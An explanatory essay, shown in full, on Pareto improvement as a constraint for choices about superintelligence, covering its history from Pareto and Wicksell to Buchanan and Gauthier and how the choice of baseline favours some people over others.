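# Pareto Improvement as a Baseline for Aggregating Preferences about the Long-Term Future

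## What a Pareto improvement is and what it is measured against

A change is a Pareto improvement over a baseline if at least one person prefers it to the baseline and no one considers it worse. It is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923). Economists like the idea because it lets them call a change good for a group without weighing one person's gain against another's loss. For example, a trade between two willing people is a Pareto improvement if no one else minds.

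Some people who write about the long-term future want to use Pareto improvement as a constraint on decisions such as how humanity will govern itself for centuries or what a very powerful AI should do. Such a decision could affect everyone alive, and most of them would have little say in it. Under these proposals, the decision may bring about only Pareto improvements on a stated point of comparison, called the baseline. The baseline could be, for example, today's world or the future people would have had if nobody had built a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. The instruction to leave no one worse off is incomplete, and much of the disagreement about these proposals concerns what it leaves unspecified.

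### Preferences, baselines and admissible options

Pareto comparisons are based on people's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes the standard framework for studying collective choice, which the economist Kenneth Arrow set up. Each person ranks the options from better to worse, with ties allowed. A person strictly prefers x to y if they rank x above y, and weakly prefers x to y if they rank x above y or level with it. The ranking must cover every pair of options and be transitive, meaning that a person who weakly prefers x to y and y to z also weakly prefers x to z. It doesn't show how strong a preference is. Arrow thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense, and Pareto comparisons don't require it.

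An option x is a Pareto improvement on a baseline b if everyone weakly prefers x to b and at least one person strictly prefers x to b. The admissible set contains all the Pareto improvements on b. If this set is empty, a rule that allows only Pareto improvements leaves everyone at b.

People often confuse Pareto improvement with Pareto optimality, which is a different property. An option is Pareto optimal if no available change from it would benefit anyone without making someone else worse off. This definition doesn't use a baseline. An arrangement in which one person owns everything can be Pareto optimal, because any change that helped someone else would take something from the owner.

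An example shows the difference. Ana, Ben and Cal each rate their current situation 5, and they have three alternatives to it. A higher number means the person likes the outcome more.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| p | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| r | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| q | 20 | 20 | 4 | 44 |

Options p and r are both Pareto improvements on the baseline. Cal neither gains nor loses from p. Neither p nor r is a Pareto improvement on the other, since Ana does better under p and Cal does better under r. Option q has by far the largest total, more than double that of p, but it is not a Pareto improvement on the baseline because one person, Cal, loses a point. It is still Pareto optimal, because every other option leaves Ana and Ben much worse off.

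### A weak demand and a strong one

Two requirements of very different strength are named after Pareto. The weak one is that a rule must never choose an option when there is another available option that everyone prefers. Arrow made this a condition on any acceptable way of combining preferences, and majority voting between pairs of options satisfies it. He called the thought behind it "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". Although few people reject the requirement, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Arrow's claim is slightly overstated, because the economist Amartya Sen showed that even the weak requirement can conflict with giving each person the final say over a private sphere.

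The strong demand forbids any action that leaves someone worse off. The proposals about the long-term future rely on this demand, which doesn't follow from the weak one. In the example, the weak demand allows q but rules out staying at the baseline, because all three people prefer r, while the strong demand rules out q and allows staying at the baseline. So the fact that nearly everyone accepts the weak demand doesn't support the strong one. Someone who wants to forbid q needs a further argument, usually about consent or about protecting people from a majority.

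The strong demand also gives the baseline a status that no other option has. Cal can stop a move from the baseline to q, but he can't stop the group from choosing p over r, although he likes r better. Under other rules, a veto can apply to any comparison. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if one keeps Arrow's other conditions but no longer requires the group's indifference to carry over from pair to pair, the only procedures left are what he called "liberum veto oligarchies". In these, a set of people, possibly just one person, gets its way whenever its members all agree, and each member can prevent the group from ranking any option above one that he or she strictly prefers. A baseline rule is milder in that its vetoes work only against losses from a single point, but harsher in that a veto always leaves the group at that point.

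### The four parts of the rule

To apply the strong demand, someone has to settle four things. The example gives a different verdict when any of them changes.

- Who counts. If the rule ignores Cal, q passes immediately. With real populations the question reaches to children, future people and other minds.
- Which of their preferences count. Suppose that q leaves Cal's own life exactly as it was, and that his 4 records only his dislike of seeing Ana and Ben so rich. This is a preference about others, one whose object is another person's life, treatment or conduct. A rule that sets such preferences aside scores Cal at 5 under q, and q passes.
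- The baseline. If Cal had started at 4, q would leave him no worse off and would pass. If Ana had started at 10, she would block both p and r.
- The rule that chooses among admissible options. With the original numbers p and r both pass, and the Pareto test cannot separate them.

It is easy to overlook the last of these, since a veto on losses feels like the whole content of the idea. But Ana gains four points from p and one from r, so whoever writes the tie-breaking rule decides most of what she gets. A rule that picks the largest total among the admissible options selects p. A rule that looks after whoever comes out lowest selects r. (The largest-total rule adds up different people's numbers, which is exactly what Arrow objected to. Using it inside the admissible set brings back the comparison that the Pareto test had avoided.)

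The group could also negotiate. What people get from a negotiation depends on what happens if it fails, which theorists call the disagreement point. This may be the same as the baseline, but the baseline determines which options are admissible, while the disagreement point determines how hard each person can push for one admissible option over another. If failed talks return everyone to 5, Cal has a reason to hold out for r, since p offers him nothing he wouldn't have anyway. If p goes through by default instead, the baseline is still 5 for everyone and q is still inadmissible, but Ana now has no reason to agree to r.

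### How a test of outcomes became a voting rule

*Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto* (Mornati, 2013) traces the idea of a Pareto improvement to an 1894 article in which Pareto tried to prove that free competition gives a society the greatest possible satisfaction. His first proof expressed each person's satisfaction as a quantity of one good and added up the quantities. The economists Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone pointed out that different people's satisfactions are different kinds of thing and can't be added. Pareto then reworked the proof to consider a small change in how firms combine the inputs to production, and asked only whether each person's satisfaction went up or down. The change certainly benefits the group if everyone's satisfaction goes up, and certainly harms it if everyone's goes down. If some people gain and others lose, knowing who gains and who loses isn't enough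 to determine whether the group benefits.

Pareto designed his test to avoid comparing different people's satisfaction, but the test does not yield a single answer. Mornati's encyclopedia entry *Pareto Optimum* explains that a society's resources allow infinitely many Pareto optimal allocations, with no way to identify the best one. Pareto more or less saw this problem, so the need for a further rule is nearly as old as the idea itself. In 1913 he answered that advice on policy has to move from pure economics to sociology, where a government compares different people's satisfaction and does so arbitrarily.

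The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell reached the strong demand by a different route, taxation. His 1896 essay, translated as Wicksell (1958), *A New Principle of Just Taxation*, opens with the remark that it contains less a new principle than a method for securing whatever justice is attainable. Under this method, parliament would vote on each spending proposal together with the taxes to pay for it, and the package would need the consent of everyone, or nearly everyone. Wicksell wanted to bring to public finance what he saw as the justice of ordinary buying and selling, where nobody pays more for a thing than he thinks it is worth. Johnson (2006), in *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule*, stresses that the person who pays is the judge of the benefit.

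Thomas (2023), in *Knut Wicksell*, quotes the core of the argument. If a project is worth more than it costs, then in theory the cost can be divided so that every party regards the project as beneficial. If no division can win everybody over, that proves the project isn't worth having, and nothing else can prove it. In the three-person example, suppose the numbers stand for something people can hand over, such as money. If Ana gives Cal two of her 20 points under q, the result is (18, 20, 6). With this payment, q, the option with the largest total, no longer leaves anyone worse off, and it is a Pareto improvement on p and r as well as on the baseline. The payment has to actually be made. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers. The original q passes that test even though Cal stays at 4.

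Wicksell's argument for rejecting whatever fails to win consent is weaker than it looks, because it depends on people voting according to what a project is worth to them, and they have reasons not to. Someone who gains from a package may still refuse it in the hope of a better share. Filoso (2026), in *The Impossible Unanimity*, adds that anyone who will enjoy a public good regardless benefits from understating its value. The Pareto test, which concerns what people prefer rather than how they vote, should therefore be kept apart from the unanimity rule, a decision procedure under which any one member can block a change. Wicksell himself fell back on large majorities, and the thresholds Filoso lists include three-quarters and seven-eighths. At seven-eighths, up to an eighth of the voters can lose and have no remedy, so approximate unanimity is a different rule from the one the argument supports.

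Wicksell attached a condition that many later admirers dropped. He held that consent produces justice only where people start from a just distribution of property, since "it would be absurd to speak of a just part of an unjust whole" (quoted in Filoso). Filoso argues that correcting an unjust starting distribution will impose losses on the rich, which a unanimity rule can never authorise. Wicksell had encountered the question of which baseline to use but, on Filoso's reading, left it open.

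According to Econlib, an online library of economics, the American economist James Buchanan translated Wicksell's essay and then built on it with Gordon Tullock in *The Calculus of Consent*. One chapter of that book, *The Rule of Unanimity* (1962), explicitly connects the Pareto test to the voting rule. An economist who refuses to compare one person's utility with another's can show that a change raises the welfare of a group only if every member consents to it. Buchanan and Tullock start from a zero point at which no collective action takes place, and they treat a majority decision much as economists treat factory smoke, since both harm people who never agreed to it. Their remedy for smoke follows Wicksell. A scheme that taxes the residents and subsidises the factory's filter can win the consent of both sides if the damage is worth more than the filter costs. The residents pay because the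 scheme's baseline is a factory that already smokes.

Buchanan and Tullock did not recommend unanimity for everyday government, because bargaining until everyone agrees takes time and effort, both of which rise steeply as the group grows. A person choosing a constitution, who can't tell which side of future votes he will be on, may reasonably accept majority rule for ordinary matters even though he will sometimes lose. If everyone reasons this way, they can all consent to the constitution without having to agree on every decision made under it. Majority rule then counts as one of several "practical expedients", and the unanimity rule remains the ideal. This reasoning depends heavily on a long run of decisions, in which people who lose one vote can win later ones. It applies poorly to a single choice that settles the future permanently, which is the kind of choice the writers on superintelligence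 have in mind.

### Two proposals for superintelligence

The best-known proposal for what a superintelligence should do on behalf of everyone is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes an AI that does what existing humans would want if they knew what it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves better. The AI acts on these extrapolated preferences to the extent that most people's agree. For example, it would not kill people, because nearly everyone would, on reflection, want it not to, but it would leave pizza toppings alone, because people might never agree on them. According to Arbital, this need not be a majority vote, because a few people who care intensely can outweigh many who care slightly. Like the Pareto tradition,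 CEV aims to act where people agree, but it includes no baseline and no promise that no one will end up below one.

*A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), by the researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as Davidad, discusses Pareto improvement in the last of its thirteen problems. The list belongs to a plan for keeping powerful AI contained and using it only for limited tasks that people can check against a formal specification, partly to buy time before anyone attempts something like CEV. Davidad holds that any use of AI large enough to change the world's course should come as close as possible to a fair Pareto improvement for all citizens, both for ethical reasons and because engineers and governments will cooperate more openly on a project they can feel good about. The improvement has to hold both by people's own judgment and from an impersonal view of their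 well-being, and an outcome could meet one of these standards for a person while failing the other.

Davidad would choose among the options by collecting specifications from all the stakeholders and looking for a Nash bargaining solution, the option that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point. The disagreement point is a random dictator, a procedure in which one person drawn by lot decides. Davidad later clarified that this person may choose only among Pareto improvements on a world with no superintelligence. Parliamentary CEV (PCEV), a variant of Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition in which delegates for each person negotiate as if votes were settled by lot, has no such restriction.

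The restriction matters a good deal to Cal because in an unrestricted draw Ana and Ben would each pick q, giving him a two-in-three chance of ending at 4. When the draw covers only admissible options, Ana picks p, Cal picks r, and Ben, who gets 6 either way, might toss a coin. On average that gives Ana 7.5, Ben 6 and Cal 5.5, and no one can end below 5. Any bargain would then start from those averages, but the world without superintelligence would still determine which options the three could bargain over.

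## The case for making no one worse off

Few advocates of a rule against making anyone worse off give the whole argument for it in one place. The argument assembled from their writings has four premises.

1. No one may impose a loss on other people without their consent.
2. A rule that forbids losses never has to weigh one person's gain against another person's loss.
3. People who know they can't lose have less reason to race or fight.
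4. If the gains ahead are very large, almost everyone can have a share of them.

The premises about consent and comparison are moral claims, and if they are true, they apply in a poor world as well as a rich one. The premises about fighting and abundance are predictions. Someone who thinks nobody has a right to veto progress could still accept these predictions and conclude that rivals will agree only to a plan that makes no one worse off.

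### Losses and consent

A man may not knock down his neighbour's house to build a road, even if the road would be worth more to him than the house is to her. He can make her an offer, and she can refuse it. Wicksell wanted taxation to work this way. The case for requiring consent looks stronger for superintelligence than for taxes, because no one can escape a superintelligence by moving abroad, as a taxpayer can escape a tax, and even people who have never heard of the project share the danger if it goes wrong.

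Davidad turns the premise into a duty. He says those who plan "pivotal processes", his term for decisive uses of AI, must aim for something "as close as possible" to a fair Pareto improvement. His practical reason for this doesn't depend on any moral theory. *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* doesn't argue for the duty itself and only points to "moral philosophy?". The words "as close as possible" also allow for the possibility that some people may lose. He expects the objectives to come from international negotiation, so consent would presumably come from states, which can sign on behalf of citizens who object.

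A survey of the field, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), restates the duty under the heading "Fair, sane pivotal processes". It counts four research agendas that address this problem, compared with 29 for AI systems whose goals go astray in unfamiliar situations. It also adds a separate demand, that the development of AI shouldn't concentrate power inappropriately. A company that kept nearly all the new wealth and made everyone else slightly richer could satisfy the Pareto test, unless people counted their lost influence as a loss. Anyone who objects to that outcome is relying on the word "fair" in the heading.

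The consent premise is most convincing when the loss is something like a demolished house. But the Pareto test counts as a loss any outcome that a person ranks below the baseline. A commenter on Davidad's list describes fanatics who want heretics to suffer. Relieving a heretic's pain, with no other effect on anyone, makes the world worse in the fanatics' view, so it isn't a Pareto improvement. Hardly anyone would say that the heretic's doctor needs the fanatics' permission. So once people care how others live, the premise is false as a general claim, and its defenders have to say which losses require consent. Davidad's list contains one candidate, a safety condition that forbids AI plans to violate "the natural boundaries of humans". Such a condition would protect a fanatic's body, and presumably his home, while giving him no say over the heretic's. But Davidad uses people's own judgment,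 rather than this condition, to define who is worse off, so the fanatic's objection still counts.

### Agreement without a common scale

Moral disagreement makes Pareto's difficulty with adding up satisfactions worse, since two people may not even agree on what to add. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks they can still trade. In *Moral Trade* (2015), he imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that she will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty as long as he gives up meat. Each now thinks the world is better than it was, and they didn't have to agree on how to weigh animal suffering against human poverty.

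In Ord's general method, each of two parties scores every available option by its own moral view. One option is the default, which is what happens if the parties don't trade. It serves as both the baseline and the disagreement point. Each party rules out the options it scores below the default, and the remaining options form the admissible set. This step requires only each party's own ranking of the options.

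Sometimes every alternative to the default leaves someone worse off. Ord describes two people who each plan to spend a Sunday afternoon on a project of their own. They would achieve more by working together, but each thinks joining the other's project is slightly worse than working alone. Suppose each gives 5 to working alone, 9 to joint work on their own project and 4 to joint work on the other's. Tossing a coin to choose the project is then worth 6.5 to each of them, which beats 5. This calculation requires scores that measure how much better each person thinks one option is than another, but the scores needn't be comparable between people. Whoever loses the toss ends at 4, below the default, so a rule against making anyone's prospects worse allows the toss, while a rule against making anyone's result worse forbids it. The choice between these rules could matter a great deal for a decision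 that people make once and can't reverse.

People with opposing goals can also trade. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. An onlooker points out that the gifts cancel out, so the two agree to send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam. Both can prefer this deal even if each believes that their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each would then see the original pair of gifts as worth $500 to their own cause, and would prefer the switch as long as a dollar to Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar to their own campaign. Preferences about how other people live, even strong and opposing ones, don't by themselves rule out a Pareto improvement, provided the parties also want something in common.

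Ord's cases support letting willing parties trade much more strongly than they support requiring everyone's approval. He points out that a moral trade is sure to make things better only in the view of the people who make it, and that outsiders may think it makes the world worse. Under a rule covering everyone, an outsider who believes that foreign aid does harm could block the Oxfam deal. Ord doubts that such harms would outweigh the benefits if people of all views traded, partly because many trades also please outsiders. He may be right, but that judgment requires weighing gains against losses, which the Pareto rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

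The rule still needs no comparisons between people when they care how others live, but this is no longer an advantage. Refusing to weigh one person's preferences against another's seems modest when they disagree about the value of poetry. In the case of the fanatic and the heretic, the same refusal means that one person's mild annoyance can block a change that would end another's agony.

### A thousand times as much to share

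The argument from abundance comes mainly from the engineer Eric Drexler, who uses "Paretotopia" for the range of outcomes in which all parties see very large gains. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in London, Drexler (2018) expects AI to automate research and development, including research on AI. Production could then grow enormously within the period that today's decision-makers plan for. He says policy still assumes growth of a few per cent a year, which makes a rival's gain look like one's own loss.

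He has two parties, A and B, divide one unit of "stuff", and then lets the total grow by half or a thousandfold. He measures each party's utility by the logarithm of its resources, so doubling a small fortune adds as much utility as doubling a large one. With base 10, every tenfold increase adds one point. If each party starts with half a unit, the utilities are as follows.

| Total to divide | Gain from an equal share | Gain from taking everything | What B has left if A takes 90% |
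|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 3.30 | 100 |

If one party takes 90 per cent of the total, the other ends up with less than a third of what it had when the total grows by half, but 200 times what it had when the total grows a thousandfold. With thousandfold growth, an equal share gives a party 3.0 of the 3.3 points it could get by taking everything. Drexler concludes that "greed brings risk" for very little extra reward, and that each party does best to aim for an outcome the others will see as reasonably fair.

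Suppose the loser of a fight keeps its original half unit and the winner takes the rest. If the total is 1.5, a party should fight rather than accept a half share only when its chance of winning is above about 58 per cent. If the total is 1,000, the chance must be above 91 per cent. With linear utility, where twice the resources are worth twice as much, the threshold is 50 per cent in both cases. Growth then doesn't make fighting less attractive, because an even chance at everything is worth as much as a half share.

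The logarithm explains less of the rise in the threshold than the table suggests. In every row, taking everything is worth 0.30 points more than an equal share, and growth makes this extra smaller only relative to the common gain. The threshold rises to 91 per cent because the loser gets none of the growth. If the winner took 90 per cent and the loser 10 per cent, a party would need a 73 per cent chance of winning whether the total was 1 or 1,000.

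In a later article, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* like his talk, Drexler concedes that the logarithm is a poor guide over such a range. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would care much more about getting $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million, although a logarithm treats the two gains as equal. He argues that what matters is how the outcomes look to people at the time they choose, so his argument requires them to make, in effect, a single decision about the whole expansion. This condition is demanding because governments and companies that decide again each year, as the growth arrives, face a new doubling every time and may think each one worth fighting over.

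*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers what would follow if AI sharply accelerated technological progress, gives theoretical reasons to think that as most people get richer, they spend more on avoiding catastrophic losses and also give such losses more weight relative to equal percentage gains. Logarithmic utility leaves out this second effect. If so, growth would make people more cautious about fighting. The prediction that decision-makers would care more about total wealth than about their share of it assumes that they know what is coming, and the new wealth might still end up in a few hands.

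People who could give everyone a share may not do so. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. The Pareto rule wouldn't force them to give much more. In Drexler's example, B is no worse off with half a unit out of 1,000, which is 0.05 per cent of the total. Abundance makes the rule easier to satisfy, so the rule protects people less against being left far behind. Drexler himself goes beyond the Pareto test by asking for a reasonable division of the gains. But he also asks for less in one respect, since his definition of a Paretotopian outcome has "(almost) no one" worse off, while the premise about consent allows no exceptions.

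### Why a better outcome for everyone may not stop a race

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies the Pareto comparison to the race to build advanced AI. Every developer would be better off if they all slowed down and put safety first than if they all sped up. Leading researchers acknowledge this, yet development keeps accelerating. In response to the objection that a developer who expects to win might prefer the race, the paper argues that nobody can be sure of winning and that a catastrophe would ruin the winner too.

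Whether this reply persuades the racers depends on what they want. Suppose one party in Drexler's example is certain to beat its rival and take all 1,000 units, unless the race ends in a disaster that leaves everyone with a thousandth of what they started with. With logarithmic utility, that party should prefer an equal share once the chance of disaster exceeds about 5 per cent. With linear utility, it should keep racing until the chance reaches about 50 per cent. So the reply persuades cautious developers who take the danger seriously, but not a developer who thinks the danger is slight or who wants resources without limit.

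Even a cautious party needs a reason to believe that the others will slow down too, since it could hold back while a rival doesn't. The premise about racing applies to people who *know* they can't lose, which requires an enforceable promise. Ord's friends already have trouble with this on a small scale. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't eating meat and also that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. Receipts and deposits can help with the first worry, but contract law can do little about the second. Some people might even start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay them to stop.

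*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that AI as capable as humans across most tasks could monitor arms control agreements and enable countries to make binding commitments, though it adds that such commitments would also be useful for coercion. Forethought expects superintelligence to make "iron-clad contracts" possible. However, the parties would need an agreement while they are still racing to build the AI that would guarantee it. Drexler wants unofficial diplomacy to produce draft agreements in advance, so that governments have something to adopt when events discredit their existing policies. In 2018 he thought there was no overlap between the technologies that policymakers found credible and those he considered realistic.

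A share of 100 units is worth little to someone whose neighbour has 900 and can take the 100 as well, whatever the two have signed. Drexler believes that defences can be good enough for unequal parties to live safely side by side. His whole argument depends on this, but he leaves it as a subject for further work.

Drexler has also considered governments that resist a deal from which they would gain. In 2025 he proposed in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that strategic pressure could be used to overcome barriers to mutual benefit instead of to extract concessions. If a reluctant state is pressed into an arrangement that it ends up preferring to the baseline, the arrangement passes the Pareto test, but the state has hardly consented. An advocate who accepts both the premise about consent and the premise about fighting may have to choose between them here.

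Guarantees may also fail to prevent a fight because the parties care about how others live. A government can be sure of its own citizens' safety and wealth and still dread the spread of a rival's religion or political system. A promise about its own territory doesn't address that fear, because it will see the spread as a loss however rich its people become.

### Wants that more resources don't satisfy

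Some goods are positional, meaning their value lies in having more than other people. Drexler suggests letting everyone grow richer together. Billionaires would stay on top and build starships, while even the poorest would have orbital spacecraft. People who care about keeping their rank would keep it, and they would gain in absolute terms. But people who want to rise in rank can do so only if someone else falls, however much wealth grows.

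Power over others is harder to deal with, as Drexler acknowledges. People object to others having great wealth partly because the wealthy tend to use it in ways that harm them, and he wants arrangements that preserve relative status while reducing oppression. But an oppressor who enjoys dominating people is worse off when he can no longer do it. If the baseline is today's world, freeing his victims is a Pareto improvement only if some compensation would make up for his loss and someone provides it.

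Other wants grow with the resources available. Forethought's examples include someone who values 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, and someone who collects galaxies for their own sake. Few people have such wants today, but they may emerge with growth, because people who have satisfied the wants that fade quickly spend the rest of their fortune on those that fade slowest. The logarithm might therefore describe people before the expansion but not afterwards. Forethought draws a similar lesson about the date of a negotiation, since people who would settle for little now may be much harder to satisfy once they are very rich. This is another point in favour of Drexler's single early decision.

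Large differences in values can make agreement easier. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* argues that rival ideologies such as deep ecology and animal welfare could both gain by cooperating. Forethought imagines one group that wants a pleasant future of a familiar kind and another that wants as much total happiness as possible. The first could have the Milky Way and the second every other galaxy within reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. The gains are smaller when groups want the same resources for incompatible purposes, such as worshipping different gods, but those groups could still split the universe and both end up far above today's baseline. Pareto improvements therefore remain available even when each side wants everything, but each side is less willing to settle for one, which weakens the prediction of peace.

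The division of the galaxies assumes that neither group minds what the other does with its portion. If the people of the Milky Way think their neighbours are creating degraded lives, distance doesn't help, and every newly settled galaxy gives them more to object to. The prediction that abundance can provide for everyone fails for them, because they want a say over other people's conduct.

Trade can sometimes make a Pareto improvement possible when preferences conflict. Forethought considers a future in which most people care little about the welfare of digital beings and a minority cares a lot. If better treatment is cheap, the minority can buy it, because the majority is nearly indifferent. Trade fails when one group holds sacred a way of life that another considers an abomination and neither will accept anything in exchange, so extra resources don't help. Which group has to put up with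 the other then depends on the baseline, since permitting the way of life where it doesn't exist makes the objectors worse off, and banning it where it does exist makes its followers worse off.

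## How the choice of comparison point favours some people over others

When two groups can't agree about a way of life, the baseline determines which of them can object. The same is true of people who care only about their own lives. Suppose a powerful AI could bring about either of two options for two new people, Ann and Ben. Option x gives Ann 9 and Ben 13, and option y gives Ann 13 and Ben 9. The options differ only in who gets which amount, so a rule that ignores names gives no reason to prefer either. But a Pareto rule may allow one and forbid the other, depending on the baseline.

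| Baseline | Ann | Ben | x (9, 13) | y (13, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's world | 10 | 10 | fails, Ann loses 1 | fails, Ben loses 1 |
| Expected future without the change | 6 | 6 | passes | passes |
| AI exists but does nothing | 8 | 12 | passes | fails, Ben loses 3 |
| Fair starting point | 12 | 8 | fails, Ann loses 3 | passes |

### Candidate baselines

Today's world is the easiest baseline to establish, because people know roughly what they have. But it ignores how their lives would have changed without the AI. If Ann and Ben, who are both at 10 today, would each have reached 15 without the AI, a change that held them at 11 would still count as an improvement, even though it would leave each of them 4 points worse off than they would have been. If they were heading for 6, a rule based on today's world would forbid both x and y and let them fall.

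Comparing each option with the future that people can expect without the change solves this problem, but the comparison then depends on a forecast instead of a record. If Ann and Ben expect to decline to 6, both x and y pass, so anyone who wants either option has a reason to exaggerate how bad things would otherwise get.

This baseline also gives an odd result when several groups work towards the same thing. Suppose two companies are each about to build an AI that will put Ann out of work and take her from 10 to 6. If either company stopped, the other would go ahead. Neither project makes Ann worse off than she would be without it, so both pass, even though she ends up 4 points down.

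Davidad's baseline, a world with no superintelligence, avoids this result because it removes both companies' AIs at once. However, it is hard to say how such a world would come about, and the answer affects how well off each person is in it. If superintelligence turns out to be too hard to build, life might go on much as it does today. If a global police force inspects every data centre, life might be worse for Ann and better for Ben, especially if Ben runs the police. The baseline also depends on why Ann and Ben are expected to fall to 6 points. If the cause is a race to build AI, they might keep their 10 points each without superintelligence, and neither option would pass. If the cause is that their soil is wearing out, they would fall anyway, and both options would pass.

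Another baseline is a world where the AI exists but does nothing. If Ben's country built the machine, Ann might have 8 and Ben 12 in that world, because even an idle machine could attract investment to his country and frighten Ann's country into spending more on defence. Only x passes against this baseline. It looks fair because Ann and Ben each gain one point, but it leaves Ann with less than the 10 she had before anyone built the machine. The baseline must also specify how long the AI does nothing. If it sits idle for a week, its builders will probably repair it or try again, which might lead to much the same future as before. Some people think this baseline would rescue Davidad's rule from those who object to the AI's existence, but others disagree.

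A fair starting point is what people would have if nobody had wronged anybody. Suppose Ben took 2 of his present 10 points from Ann. Returning them gives a baseline of 12 for Ann and 8 for Ben. Against this baseline, only y is a Pareto improvement, and again each of them gains one point. Ben will object that y leaves him with one point less than he has today.

Whoever sets the baseline can therefore choose between x and y without openly favouring either person. In this example, a neutral-sounding law that no one may end up worse off than under an inactive AI gives Ben 4 points more than he would get under y.

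### Fair and unfair starting points

Unlike Wicksell, Buchanan (1975) doesn't require people to start from a just distribution of property. "We start from here, from where we are," he writes in *The Limits of Liberty*, because real people can't reach an agreement from any other position. To explain how they could have acquired their present rights, he imagines what they would hold without a state.

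In Buchanan's simplest case, two people want the same scarce good, and each spends effort seizing and guarding it. They reach a balance, which he calls the natural distribution, when neither would benefit from more effort. In his numerical example, one person gets 9 and the other gets 2. If they agree to respect each other's holdings, they save the effort of attack and defence and rise to 19 and 7. Econlib describes the first part of such a bargain as a "disarmament contract". Both gain, so the agreement is a Pareto improvement, but the weaker person's share still reflects his weakness. Buchanan accepts this and says that nothing suggests people must enter the negotiation as equals.

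Econlib's *Limits of Liberty Reading Guide* (2019) quotes a passage in which James Buchanan argues that both sides may gain by accepting a contract of slavery, because each spends less on fighting. Compared with a world without a state, such a contract would count as a Pareto improvement. Once slavery becomes the new baseline, the owners can demand payment for freeing the slaves. In 1833 Britain's Parliament voted £20 million in compensation for slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved.

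Buchanan was explaining how rights could arise by agreement, and his explanation doesn't require the result to be just. His starting point has one practical advantage, because strong people won't willingly sign an agreement that gives them less than they could get by fighting.

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that rational people would not keep an agreement reached from a starting point of coercion. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he imagines masters who free their slaves in return for a promise to go on serving. Both sides gain, because the masters save the cost of guards and the slaves are no longer beaten. But once the coercion ends, the freed people have no reason to keep serving.

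Gauthier therefore removes the gains from coercion before bargaining begins. His "proviso", adapted from John Locke, forbids people from improving their own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. By his test, one person worsens another's situation if the other would have been better off in the first person's absence. Someone who pushes a woman into a river worsens her situation, but a passer-by who fails to pull her out doesn't, because she would have drowned without him too. In the Ann and Ben example, Ann would have had 12 in Ben's absence, so the 2 points Ben stole go back to her before they negotiate.

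Gauthier's argument that an unfair agreement won't last assumes that the coercion ends. A master who keeps his whips may be able to enforce the agreement for years. A country with a superintelligence might be able to enforce one permanently, and the weaker side would then comply however unjust the starting point was.

The proviso also leaves many inequalities in place. Under it, a rich man owes nothing to the starving woman next door if she would be starving without him. Old wrongs make the baseline hard to work out. If Ben's great-grandfather drove Ann's family off its land, nobody knows what Ann would own if he had never lived, or whether she would have been born. The further a fair baseline is from the way things are now, the more some people stand to lose from it and the harder it is to get them to agree.

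### Damaging a rival before the count starts

Suppose that today's baseline is 10 for each person, so neither x nor y passes. Ben learns that the Pareto test will be applied next year, with whatever people have then as the baseline. He sabotages Ann's business, which reduces her to 8 and leaves him at 10. Option x now passes because Ann would gain 1 and Ben would gain 3. Option y still fails because it would leave Ben at 9. Ann ends up with 9, which is less than she had before the sabotage, although both count as having gained under the test.

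Ben may be willing to accept a loss for this. If the sabotage lowers his own score by half a point, he starts next year at 9.5, can still block y, and ends up with 13. Only a loss of a full point or more makes y admissible as well, and then a further rule has to choose between the two.

If the baseline is a forecast, a threat can change it without any sabotage. Ben could threaten to burn Ann's crops unless she accepts x. If everyone believes him, the expected future without x becomes worse for Ann, and x becomes a Pareto improvement on it. In the same sense, handing over money is an improvement for a robbery victim who expects to be killed otherwise.

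A factory owner who expects a subsidy like the one in Buchanan and Tullock's smoke example has a reason to build a dirtier factory. Ord similarly worries that people might start eating meat so that someone will pay them to stop. An AI developer could also race ahead, making everyone's future more dangerous, and then demand a large share of the gains in return for slowing down.

One remedy is a baseline from before anyone expected the rule to apply. This makes Ben's sabotage useless, but it also protects everything that people had stolen by that date. Gauthier's proviso would undo both the sabotage and the older thefts, if someone could establish who had made whom worse off. Davidad's baseline removes one advantage, since an AI that doesn't exist in the baseline can't improve its owner's position there, but people can still harm each other in other ways before the comparison.

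### Prospects beforehand and results afterwards

When outcomes are uncertain, a Pareto rule can apply to either people's prospects or their results, as with the coin toss over Ord's two Sunday projects. If Ann and Ben, who each have 10 today, tossed a coin between x and y, each could expect 11 on average, but the loser would end up with 9.

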